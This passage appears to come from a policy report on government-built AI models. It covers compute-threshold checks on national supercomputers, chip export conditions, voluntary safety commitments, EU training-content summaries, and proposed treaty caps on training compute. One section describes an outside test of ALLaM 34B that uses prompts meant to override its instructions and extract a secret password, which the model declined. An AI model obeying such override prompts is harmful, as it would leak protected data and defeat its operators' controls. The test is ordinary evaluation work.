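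Switzerland allocates time on Alps in larger blocks. In 2025 ETH Zurich reported that the Swiss AI Initiative had access to more than 20 million GPU-hours a year, shared among hundreds of researchers. At the compute per GPU-hour achieved in training Apertus, that is about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the European systemic-risk threshold. A committee that checked only the yearly block would know that the initiative could train a model above the threshold, but not whether it planned to, so applying a threshold on Alps would require someone to review individual training runs.

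A committee could do this with four numbers from the applicant: the GPU-hours requested, the model's active parameters, the planned training tokens, and the compute already used for any model it starts from. The committee would calculate the planned compute with the 6ND formula and add the earlier compute. It could check the planned compute against the GPU-hours requested. A GH200 can perform at most about 7.1 × 10^18 8-bit operations in an hour, which sets a ceiling. The Apertus team achieved about 1.1 × 10^18 in practice, which gives a realistic estimate.

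The table applies this check to the 10^25 threshold. The last two requests are hypothetical.

| Request | Ceiling (FLOP) | Realistic estimate (FLOP) | Compute already in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine: 500,000 hours | 3.6 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^23 | None, according to Cosine, though its technical plans suggest otherwise | Cannot cross from scratch; confirm the starting point |
| A start-up with the maximum award, from scratch: 1 million hours | 7.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | None | Cannot cross |
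| More training for Apertus 1.5 70B: 3 million hours | 2.1 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 7.1 to 7.6 × 10^24 | Likely to cross |
| A new model from scratch: 9 million hours | 6.4 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | None | On the line; review the plan |

No request for fewer than 1.4 million GPU-hours could reach 10^25 FLOP from scratch, so the committee could approve most projects without further questions. The starting model can matter more than the hours requested. Apertus 1.5 70B, for example, needs only about 2.1 to 2.6 million more GPU-hours to cross the threshold, less than a third of what a new model would need in practice.

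If a project is likely to cross the compute threshold, the committee could release its computing hours in stages. The applicant might have to submit a safety plan before receiving the first block, and let an outside evaluator test an intermediate version of the model before receiving the last. The committee could tell from the supercomputer's records whether the project had used more hours than planned. In Britain, the evaluator could be the AI Security Institute. A grant agreement could give it access without a new law, at least to models trained on Isambard-AI.

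This procedure doesn't suit some projects. Doubleword, another start-up with time on Isambard-AI, works on running existing models more cheaply, so its GPU-hours don't measure training. NVIDIA describes a third start-up, Cursive, as building systems that learn continuously from new data. Such systems have no final training run after which to add up the total. The committee would instead have to set a date for each review, or a number of hours after which the company must report back.

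The committee would also miss anything the applicant did elsewhere. A company could train a model to just below the threshold on Isambard-AI and finish it on a commercial cloud. To deal with this, the government could make the grant conditions apply to the model wherever it is trained, so that the company would have to report later training.

### States that have chips already

Conditions on supply do not affect a state that has all the chips it needs. China comes closest to this because Huawei and other Chinese companies design their own AI chips, although American controls still limit how they make them. Britain and Switzerland do not make such chips but already have thousands. Either could pass 10^25 FLOP in a few months on its existing national machine, and a new licence condition would not change that.

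The Gulf states are much more exposed. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, describes the Emirates and Saudi Arabia as having placed a huge bet on NVIDIA. HUMAIN's other suppliers are also American. It now runs systems with AMD's chips for customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The OECD's entry on the company, *HumAIn*, lists a deal with Qualcomm that includes a semiconductor design centre. Buying from several American companies protects HUMAIN if one of them fails, but the same bureau in Washington controls exports from all of them. A Saudi chip design might eventually loosen that control, though HUMAIN would still need a foreign factory to make the chips.

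### Whose interests a licence serves

A government that licenses chips will use that power for its own foreign policy. The July 2026 rule's reasons for favouring the Emirates include their help against Iran, their role as a trading partner and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, none of which concerns whether a model is safe. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connects the change to American strategy on Iran and to revenue for American technology companies. A Middle East Institute (2026) memo places the HUMAIN and G42 approvals within what it calls "Compute Diplomacy".

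Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States had received in return for relaxing the controls. It could have asked for safety conditions. But no federal law requires OpenAI or Google to test a frontier model, so the United States would have been asking HUMAIN to accept duties that it does not impose on its own companies, and Saudi Arabia could reasonably have called that protectionism.

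The policy is also unstable. Within two years, the Emirates went from a national limit on chip imports, under a rule that nobody enforced, to access without a license for their government. A later administration could reverse this just as quickly. A safety condition would last longer if Washington published it and applied it to every foreign buyer above a certain size, because an exception for an ally would then be visible. Diplomats would have less to bargain with, which is probably the main reason to doubt they would agree.

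### When the host sets its own terms

A government can waive the conditions on its own supercomputer. If British ministers badly wanted a national model to succeed, they could tell the programme to release the remaining computing hours before the safety tests were finished, and no outside body would have standing to object. The conditions would therefore be weakest for the project the government cared about most, though they would still bind companies such as Cosine in ordinary cases.

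Publishing the terms and requiring ministers to give written reasons for any exception would help. Sharing the machine would help more. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, divides time on its machines between the EU and the host countries. A host country could waive a safety condition on its own share but not on the EU's, and a training run large enough to cross 10^25 FLOP might well need both shares. Isambard-AI and Alps each belong to one country, so Britain and Switzerland would have to create an outside check of this kind themselves.

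## What state developers have promised, tested and published

When no law or supplier's conditions bind a state developer, outsiders depend on what it chooses to promise and publish. In 2024 two Abu Dhabi organisations promised to set public limits on the risks they would accept. One did so, and the other had published nothing by the end of 2025. Some of the fullest public records come from developers that never made that promise, including the Swiss universities behind Apertus and a Polish ministry.

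### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government described all 16 as technology companies, although one was the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the government research institute that makes Falcon. The 16 also included G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that is a borderline state developer. A sovereign fund backs it and the Emirati national security adviser chairs it, but private investors, including Microsoft, also own shares.

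*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, commits each signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the developer would stay below them. In the extreme case, signatories would not develop or deploy a model at all. They also promised to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect unreleased weights from theft and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

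The commitments give home governments a role in checking this. Signatories should seek their government's views on thresholds where appropriate, and share details too sensitive to publish with it or another trusted body. An American company would be sharing them with an outsider, but TII is part of the Abu Dhabi government, so it would be reporting to something close to its owner.

Four more organisations joined later, bringing the total to 20. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps an index of published frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, it listed 12 signatories with a published framework. TII and MiniMax, the Chinese company that trained humain-m3 for HUMAIN, were among six with none. SDAIA and HUMAIN, which was founded a year after the summit, are not signatories.

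The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so TII could argue that they never covered Falcon. But the Korean company Naver and the American start-up Magic were not leading the field either, and both published frameworks. If TII thought the commitments did not apply to its models, it could have said so in a one-page framework.

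### What G42 would do about a dangerous model

G42 announced its framework on 6 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. The framework sets two capability thresholds, one for biological weapons and one for cyberattacks. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory training develop a weapon, or help design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. G42 mentions autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible additions.

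Each threshold corresponds to a level of protection, from 1 to 4, against misuse and against theft of the weights. At the top level, a deployed model should withstand attackers backed by a state programme. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the rule that G42 must restrict deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary protection against misuse, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the necessary security.

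Under this rule, only weak security requires G42 to stop development. The company could keep making a model more capable after concluding that it was too dangerous to release, as long as the model was secure against theft. Microsoft's policy is stricter on this point, because Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds any risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

METR checks these policies for nine elements, such as thresholds and conditions for halting development. Six of the 12 policies, including G42's, contain all nine. However, METR helped G42 develop its policy, so it is not an entirely independent judge. The comparison also doesn't cover whether companies followed their policies.

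G42's safeguards against misuse are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from "bad actors". They do not address what a legitimate government customer might do with a model, and G42's most obvious government customer is its own government. This gap would matter less if the company had no ties to a state. G42 (2025) also promised independent audits and public transparency measures. These are the parts of the framework that outsiders could check, which matters because a company can change a voluntary policy whenever it likes.

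### Who has signed the European code

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories of the EU's voluntary code for model providers, plus xAI for the safety chapter alone. None is a ministry, government institute or university.

The Swiss state controls one signatory, Fastweb, an Italian telecoms firm that released a model with 7 billion parameters in March 2026. Fastweb belongs to Swisscom, and the Swiss Confederation owns just over half of Swisscom. The Swiss state's own universities have not signed.

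A developer's decision not to sign the code is weak evidence about how safe its model is. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and no state developer's model is known to be in that category. A smaller provider would sign mainly to have an agreed way of documenting its model and its copyright policy. The Apertus team says it is not a signatory but refers readers to a document it calls "our Code of Practice", so it has produced some of the documentation without making the formal commitment.

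### The training summary for Apertus 1.5

For version 1.5, the Apertus team filled in the official template for the training summary that the AI Act requires. The eight-page summary, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), is dated 17 July. It lists the large datasets with links and licences. These datasets include web pages, computer code, legal texts and recordings of the European Parliament. The team used no data from its own users and bought no licences from publishers.

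The team reports that if a website's owner had opted out of any of the common AI crawlers by January 2025, it removed that site's pages, even from copies collected as early as 2013. But some of the training data is more recent, running up to April 2026. Owners who opted out between those dates depend on the data's collectors having respected their request.

The form also names the Swiss National AI Institute, a partnership between ETH Zurich and EPFL, as the provider of Apertus. This partly settles who is responsible for the model, but the European Commission would still need to establish whether the partnership is a legal person that it can fine.

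The field for an authorised representative in the EU contains only the template's instruction that it applies to providers established outside the Union. Switzerland is outside the Union. The team is probably relying on the exemption for open-source models, but it does not say so on the form.

The Apache 2.0 licence alone does not secure that exemption. Anyone who downloads Apertus 1.5 from Hugging Face must first agree to share an email address and username with the team, according to the model card from EPFL and its partners. A provider can lose the exemption by requiring this kind of registration. The team could answer that the licence lets anyone republish the weights, so users can get a copy without registering. If the Commission disagreed, the Swiss partners would need a representative and technical documentation. They could remove the risk by dropping the registration requirement.

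### How outside researchers graded it

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries with a method from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The researchers ask up to 242 questions about each document and weight each one from 1 to 25. For example, stating the provider's name is worth 5 points, and writing the date in the correct format is worth 1.

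The researchers combine the answers into two percentages, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* (2026) sets the grades: an A+ requires 95 per cent, a B+ 80 and a C 50, and anything under 25 is an F. The researchers chose the weights by judgement. They grade the document without auditing the data, and assume that an answer is true unless the document contradicts it.

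The summary for the first Apertus model scored 92.90 per cent for transparency and 97.14 per cent for usefulness, the highest scores in the AI Accountability Lab's initial research. Only four providers had published a summary at that time, in early 2026, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*.

Apertus 1.5 did much worse at first, scoring 54.24 and 60.99 per cent in an August evaluation, AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026). Nearly all the loss came from one section, where the team had ticked a box to say that it used web crawlers but gave no details about them. That section scored 2.35 per cent for transparency and zero for usefulness. Every other section scored at least 75 per cent.

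This exposes a weakness in the method. A provider that ticks "no" has no further questions to answer and gets full marks for the section, as the Apertus team did for user data. A provider that wrongly denied using crawlers could therefore score higher than one that admitted using them but gave no details. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template calls for them.

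By early December the lab had raised Apertus 1.5's grades to B+ and A+. The team may have supplied the missing details, since the lab invites providers to report updates.

### Other public models, and private ones

Poland is the clearest case of a government acting as a provider under the AI Act. Six universities and public research institutes built PLLuM, a family of Polish language models, for the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The ministry supervises the project and owns the results, according to *PLLuM*, a page by OPI PIB, one of the six institutions. AI Accountability Lab's *PLLuM 2512 Base* lists the ministry as the provider of a version with 12 billion parameters. The summary is dated 11 May 2026, ten days before the model was released. The ministry has therefore taken on a provider's duty, although it did not train any of the models itself.

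The table compares public bodies with some private providers, using the grades in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* in early December 2026.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (2025) | Swiss universities | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss universities | B+ | A+ |
| PLLuM 12B base | Polish ministry | B+ | C+ |
| FastwebMIIA | Fastweb, controlled by the Swiss state | C | C+ |
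| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias, a French start-up | A+ | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| M3 | MiniMax | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The lab found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. It also listed 46 models that, based on a preliminary analysis, should have a summary but do not seem to have one. All 46 come from private companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

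Falcon and ALLaM are on none of the lab's lists, but their developers have not necessarily broken the law. The older Falcon models and ALLaM 7B are still in their grace period, the 2026 Falcon models may be too, and HUMAIN launched ALLaM 34B only in Saudi Arabia. MiniMax's summary covers M3, the model underneath humain-m3. If HUMAIN offers humain-m3 in the EU and counts as the provider, it will need to describe the trillion tokens of Arabic training as well.

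### Safety tests by the developers

A training summary describes what went into a model, not how the model behaves. For the first Apertus model, Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran standard safety benchmarks and tested prompts by hand. They published these prompts, grouped into malicious use and misguided use, and stated which risks they considered out of scope. A separate test covers nine kinds of harm, such as enabling discrimination, spreading dangerous misinformation and responding badly to someone at risk of self-harm. Most of these are harms to individuals or groups, whereas G42's thresholds concern weapons and cyberattacks.

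The team also reported that an automatic detector had wrongly marked a response as toxic and that LinguaSafe, a multilingual safety benchmark, had problems. Faults in testing tools matter more for Apertus than for most models, because a tool that works in English may fail in many of the languages Apertus covers.

Another experiment tested whether the model would repeat its training data word for word. During training, the team skipped about one token in 50 when correcting the model's predictions, so that the model would not learn any long passage in full. In tests on passages that appeared in training up to 128 times, the method strongly suppressed exact copying, though the team also published cases where it failed. The result is more reassuring to publishers than to people worried about dangerous uses.

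In a safety notice, the team warned that Apertus may still invent facts and produce toxic text, and that nobody should deploy it without adapting it to the task and testing it further. This leaves much of the safety work to users such as the canton of Ticino. The team released its evaluation code and intermediate versions of the model, which give those users unusually good material for that work.

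TII gave users of Falcon 40B a similar warning in 2023, stating in the model card that the model would carry stereotypes common on the web and recommending guardrails for any production use. With open weights, a developer can do little more than warn, because anyone who downloads the model can train away its safe behaviour, so testing before release is more important. If TII had published a framework, the public would know what test result would lead it to withhold a model.

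SDAIA's early tests of ALLaM mostly measured quality. For a 2024 paper on the model family, SDAIA's team had people compare several models' answers to Arabic questions on seven subjects, including ethics. Good answers had to be free of toxicity, hate speech and bias. The 13-billion-parameter ALLaM came second to GPT-4. Because the test combined safety with general quality, it can't show how often a model gives a harmful answer.

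### An outside test of ALLaM 34B

HUMAIN kept the weights of ALLaM 34B private and offered no API at launch, so Omer Nacar, a researcher in Riyadh, tested it through the chat window in August 2025. For *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, he wrote 23 prompts and entered each five times, which gave 115 answers. Three other language models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored every answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, instruction following, safety and, where relevant, use of the right dialect.

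| Type of prompt | Average mark out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Mixed Arabic and English; writing tasks | 4.92 |
| Factual knowledge | 4.77 |
| Reasoning | 4.64 |
| Safety | 4.54 |
| Arabic dialects | 4.21 |
| Attempts to override instructions, bypass safeguards or extract hidden data | 4.20 each |

When a prompt told the model to ignore its instructions and write a secret password, it consistently apologised and declined. In another safety prompt, Nacar asked who was the first human to live in the future and told the model to say so if it did not know. It did so every time. A model could pass all these mild tests and still help a determined user plan an attack.

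The marks are also hard to interpret. Each is an average over all the measures that applied, so a fluent answer raises the safety figure. Every answer in the last row received exactly 4.20, an average that three judges giving whole marks can produce on five measures but not on four. The mark for dialect therefore seems to have counted even where it was irrelevant. Four fives and a one for dialect average 4.20, so a perfect refusal may have lost points for a reason unrelated to safety.

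Nacar acknowledges that the prompt set was small and that he relied on AI judges, though a human check of some answers largely agreed with them. He tested no other model, so readers cannot tell whether 4.54 is good. Because he had access only to the chat service, he could not separate the model's behaviour from the effects of any filters around it, and HUMAIN can change either without notice. The study is useful evidence only that ALLaM 34B handled simple abuse in one month of 2025.

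A government AI institute could test these models further. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded several of DeepSeek's models and evaluated them on its own servers. Britain's AI Security Institute, or a similar body, could do the same with Falcon or Apertus without asking permission. To test ALLaM 34B, it would need HUMAIN's cooperation or would have to use the chat window, as Nacar did. These institutes mostly concentrate on the most capable models, so they have little reason to test a state developer's.

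### Does public ownership go with more disclosure?

Apertus, the university project, discloses the most. Its developers publish the weights, data, code and test prompts, and their training summaries rank near the top. Among government bodies, the Polish ministry completed a summary of fair quality on time, while TII publishes weights freely but missed the deadline for its safety framework. Among state-backed companies, G42 published a detailed framework, Fastweb published a summary of average quality, and HUMAIN has kept its most capable ALLaM model closed.

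Openness seems to affect a model's transparency grade more than ownership does. Of the 13 models graded B+ or higher, three come from public bodies. Most of the other ten come from small private developers or non-profit groups, several of which also release their weights and data. These developers have less to lose from describing their data than a company such as OpenAI, which faces competitors and copyright lawsuits. The applicable law also differs, since Poland is in the EU and the Gulf developers have supplied some of their models only in their home countries.

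There are too few cases to show that this pattern is causal. But the Swiss Confederation owns the two universities behind Apertus and controls Fastweb through Swisscom, so comparing them holds the owner roughly constant. The universities, which set out to build an open model, earned an A and a B+ for transparency, while Fastweb earned a C, about the same as Google or Mistral.

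## Should compute caps bind governments? Treaty proposals and the arguments

State developers that publish safety information voluntarily can stop doing so, and some researchers and campaigners therefore want a treaty that limits the size of anyone's training runs, including governments'. No such treaty exists, and the proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand. The lowest would prevent the Swiss universities from training Apertus 70B again, while no known state model comes near the highest.

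### The draft agreement from MIRI

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text for the United States and China to sign first. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Further training of a model that predates the agreement would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same figures.

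Article IV binds governments directly. Each party promises not to conduct a run above the limits or permit one within its jurisdiction. It would therefore not matter whether Falcon's developer is an agency or a company, though this matters a great deal under New York law.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement and oversee a new technical body. For every run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to show that body its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in writing, on site, and either country's inspectors could refuse. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

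The proposed treaty also covers military computers, though the technical body could inspect sensitive sites less intrusively. The body could also allow exceptions for purposes such as medicine or self-driving vehicles, subject to an American or Chinese veto. Existing models could stay in use, because many are open-weight and nobody could recall them.

Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions. As a last resort, members could attack facilities that were developing superintelligence. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence. Read literally, that presumption would cover a Swiss government that stayed outside the agreement and trained Apertus 70B again.

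### Other ways to set a limit

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a much higher cap of 10^27 FLOP, which he says was more than any model had used at the time. He would also limit each running system to 10^20 FLOP per second. His plan needs "agreements between governments to stop themselves", and he lists the EU AI Act's exemption for military AI among its flaws. But he proposes no separate inspection procedure for armed forces.

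Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* set out one way to introduce the cap. The US government would first ask companies to stop any run above it, but this request would not cover a foreign public authority such as SDAIA. Later, the countries that make advanced chips would negotiate a treaty and set up an international agency. Large clusters would need regular permission to keep computing, and their chips would report their use to the agency. The chips can check for this permission whether a ministry or a company is using them.

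The campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to keep anyone, including rogue states, from building superintelligence for 20 years. Aguirre describes it as more centralised than his own proposal, because it would move all frontier development into a single international body. ControlAI's separate brief for national governments recommends a regulator that licenses companies above compute thresholds and can withdraw their licences or delete their systems if they break its prohibitions. A ministry that trains its own model is not a company, so a country could adopt the brief in full and leave its own projects unlicensed.

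An earlier draft treaty, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), avoids that gap by having the states themselves agree not to develop AI above a "Moratorium Threshold".

Belfield proposes no cap. His paper, posted in July 2025, describes four institutions that could grow out of existing ones:

- national rules for companies that train frontier models, starting with risk assessments before training;
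- an international agency that monitors whether countries apply such rules;
- a chip agreement that stops countries without certified rules from importing advanced chips;
- a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies to train frontier models.

The chip agreement would pressure governments only to regulate their companies. Saudi Arabia could pass a good law for private developers, receive its certificate, and then train a model inside SDAIA, its government AI authority, that the law doesn't cover. The certifying agency could close this loophole by certifying a country only if its public projects follow the same rules.

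| Proposal | Limit on training | Whom it binds | Government and military projects | Who checks | Existing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of existing models | States and everyone in their territory | Covered, with lighter checks at sensitive sites | A new technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Stay in use |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | Countries that host AI, and developers through their laws | Covered in principle | An international agency, through the chips | Stay in use, within the speed limit |
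| *A Narrow Path* and ControlAI's brief | No superintelligence for 20 years; licences above compute thresholds | Everyone under the plan; companies under the brief | Covered by the plan but not by the company licences | National regulators and international institutions | Regulators can delete systems that break their prohibitions |
| Belfield's institutions | None; closer scrutiny from 10^26 FLOP | Companies directly, states through chip supply | Only indirectly | National regulators, monitored by an international agency | Stay in use |

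### Could Falcon, ALLaM and Apertus be trained again?

None of the state models with a usable compute estimate reaches 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. MIRI's draft agreement would forbid the training runs behind several of these models. The next table shows what would happen if their developers tried to repeat those runs after the agreement took effect.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Under MIRI's draft |
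|---|---|---|
| Tuning the larger Welsh model | About 1.8 × 10^22 | Needs American and Chinese approval |
| ALLaM 7B | 2.2 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| Falcon 40B | 2.4 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| Updating Apertus 8B to version 1.5 | 1.9 × 10^23 | Forbidden if the old weights predate the agreement |
| Updating Apertus 70B to version 1.5 | 8.4 × 10^23 | Forbidden if the old weights predate the agreement |
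| ALLaM 34B | 1.1 × 10^24 if it used as many tokens as the 7B | Forbidden, narrowly |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 3.7 × 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Apertus 70B | 6.74 × 10^24 | Forbidden |

The Swiss team could train a new 8B model on 19 trillion tokens, using 9.1 × 10^23 FLOP. But the lower limit for existing models would stop it from training the old 8B model on 4 trillion more tokens, which takes about a fifth of the compute. Scher and colleagues set the lower limit because many existing models have already used far more than 10^24 FLOP, so even modest further training might make them dangerous. That reason does not apply to a model as small as Apertus 8B, for which a limit on the combined compute of original and further training would be more sensible.

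The same rule would determine whether Cosine could train Lumen Sovereign. With approval, the company could use its allocation of 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train a new model. If Cosine is instead enlarging somebody else's model, as its technical plans suggest, the run would be more than five times the limit.

The 10^27 FLOP cap in *Keep the Future Human* would affect none of these developers soon. The largest Apertus model has used less than a hundredth of that amount. The whole Alps supercomputer would take more than nine years to reach the cap at the speed the Swiss team achieved. The 35,000 chips that the United States approved for HUMAIN would take about three years.

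Aguirre would count more compute than the EU does, however, because he includes the training of any model that produced synthetic data for the new one. The Welsh team used models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to translate its training data. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1. If the translation models took similar amounts, adding them to the Llama model on which the Welsh model was built would bring the total above 10^25, Aguirre's proposed reporting threshold. A small university project would then have to report like a large laboratory, mostly because of computation that others had done.

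### Does ownership change the danger?

People who want caps to cover states argue that a model's danger depends on its capabilities, not its owner. A reader commenting on *International treaty for global compute caps* applied this to a proposal that would have exempted a multinational AI consortium. The reader argued that if nobody knows how to build such a system safely, it makes no difference whether OpenAI, the US military or an international organisation builds it.

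ALLaM 7B's capabilities, for example, did not change when its weights moved from a public authority's project to a state-owned company's. A thief who copied the weights would also get the same model from either owner.

Public ownership does change the kind of risk, though it does not reliably reduce it. Some public developers are probably more careful than a company would be with an equally capable model. The Swiss universities have no shareholders pressing for an early release, and a ministry might accept a delay that a start-up could not. But governments also have uses for AI that most companies do not, such as weapons and the surveillance of dissidents. They race as well. Aguirre thinks that military leaders who discuss the technology in private ask how to get it first.

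The claim supports equal limits but not a particular threshold, so a government can accept equal treatment and still reasonably object to where the cap is set. No one has shown that Apertus 70B is dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they think models at that scale are still safe and want a margin for progress. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after two years, a run at the cap could match one that used to take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the first Apertus 70B needed.

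### Would an exemption attract the most powerful models?

If a treaty limited companies but not governments, a government that wanted a larger model could train it in a ministry. ALLaM's transfer from SDAIA to HUMAIN took only a few months, and nothing suggests that a move in the other direction would take longer. A government could also hire a company to train the model and claim the project as its own.

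No government is known to have done this to escape an AI rule. HUMAIN is moving away from the state because it wants outside investors and a stock market listing. A ministry would find it harder to pay AI researchers what they can earn elsewhere, and it would lose the income from selling the model. For an ordinary commercial product, those drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefit of avoiding a safety report.

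But no existing rule forbids a large run, so none has given anyone a strong reason to move, whereas a cap would. The governments most likely to use an exemption also care least about commercial income, because they want the model for intelligence or defence. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, and warned that this could change as governments understood what superintelligence would mean for them. An exemption would also undermine the limit on companies, which would object that it held them back while a foreign army caught up.

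Arms control has usually bound governments. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, almost all of which belonged to navies, and required the signatories to scrap dozens of ships. A rule that restricted private shipyards but exempted navies would have been pointless. The treaty also shows how such limits can fail, since Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw and the limits lapsed two years later.

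### Power over citizens and rivals

A cap that exempted governments would leave them the only owners of the strongest new models. Aguirre's list of the dangers of concentrated power includes large companies, AI systems themselves, and governments that use AI to maintain their own power. Officials who can refuse an order are one of the checks on a ruler, and a ruler with a capable model needs fewer officials to read messages, write propaganda or run the police.

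This worry is more serious in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates than in Switzerland, because neither Gulf state has an elected parliament that can remove the government. It also depends on whether the model is kept secret. The Swiss universities gain little power over anyone by training Apertus, because they publish the weights. Publishing a publicly owned model can spread power, since any citizen can run it.

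A cap on training is a weak protection against surveillance, however. A government can monitor its citizens with small, specialised models or rent a large one from a foreign company. ALLaM 7B, which can read Arabic, needed only about a fifth of the training compute that MIRI's limit allows. Aguirre's limit on speed addresses the problem more directly, because it restricts how much computation a running system can use. But it applies to each connected system, so a police force might run thousands of separate copies, each far below the limit.

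The argument is stronger when it concerns rivals. If only one government had a much more capable model, it might break into its neighbours' networks or plan a war better than they could. A cap that binds all states prevents any of them from gaining such a lead through new training, but it does not remove the lead that some already have. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese developers could keep using their best existing models, while the Gulf states and Switzerland would be forbidden to train anything comparable.

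The checks on a treaty also give power to whoever runs them. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse central control over chips and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a fair answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doubts it will compare the treaty with ordinary politics and may worry more about the new powers than about the models.

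### Who answers to whom

Opponents of binding governments to compute caps argue that a public developer is already accountable, because a minister can stop a project and voters can remove the minister. They ask why a democracy should also need permission from an international body.

Domestic accountability works best for harms within a country's own borders. If a Swiss public office made bad decisions on benefit claims using Apertus, the people harmed could go to court or complain to politicians. Someone in Kenya whose bank was attacked with a European government's model could not vote in that government's elections. A treaty gives other countries a say over risks that cross their borders.

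Domestic control over government models may also be weaker than it looks, because Gulf ministers do not answer to voters and the Swiss model, Apertus, is not run by ministers. In the United States, the legal think tank LawAI argues that Congress needs new ways to oversee the government's own use of AI. If existing oversight there is too weak, being a democracy is not enough to justify an exemption.

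### Secret work and foreign inspectors

Armed forces have good reasons to keep their computers away from foreign inspectors. A list of training data could reveal what an intelligence agency collects, and the model could reveal what the agency is looking for.

Inspectors need to see very little to confirm that a site does no training. Training currently requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. An inspector could check that the connections are slow, or measure power use from outside, without reading any data. Similarly, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh trucks leaving certain former missile factories, and sometimes X-ray them, but could not enter the factories.

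The oversight in MIRI's draft is much harder to reconcile with the secrecy of a military training run. Suppose the British defence ministry wanted to tune a large model on classified reports and needed 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about as much as the Welsh model. Under the draft, it would have to show the data to the technical body's staff and get written approval from a Chinese official on site. The inspectors could not take data away, but they could remember what they saw, and no British government would agree to these terms.

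The draft does not need this clause to prevent dangerous training. The run would use a fifth of the draft's 10^23 FLOP limit on further training, and checking the amount of computation would be enough to confirm this. If the draft required full access only for runs close to its limits, monitors would lose some ability to spot new training methods, which is one of the reasons for monitoring smaller runs, but a defence ministry could at least consider the treaty.

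### Dependence on the leading countries

Smaller countries object for a different reason. Most buy their chips abroad and rely on American or Chinese models, and a cap could make that dependence permanent by keeping them from catching up.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, offer a way to see what a country would lose. The authors, who work at the consultancy Accenture and write in a personal capacity, describe a country's control over AI as a weighted sum:

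S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N

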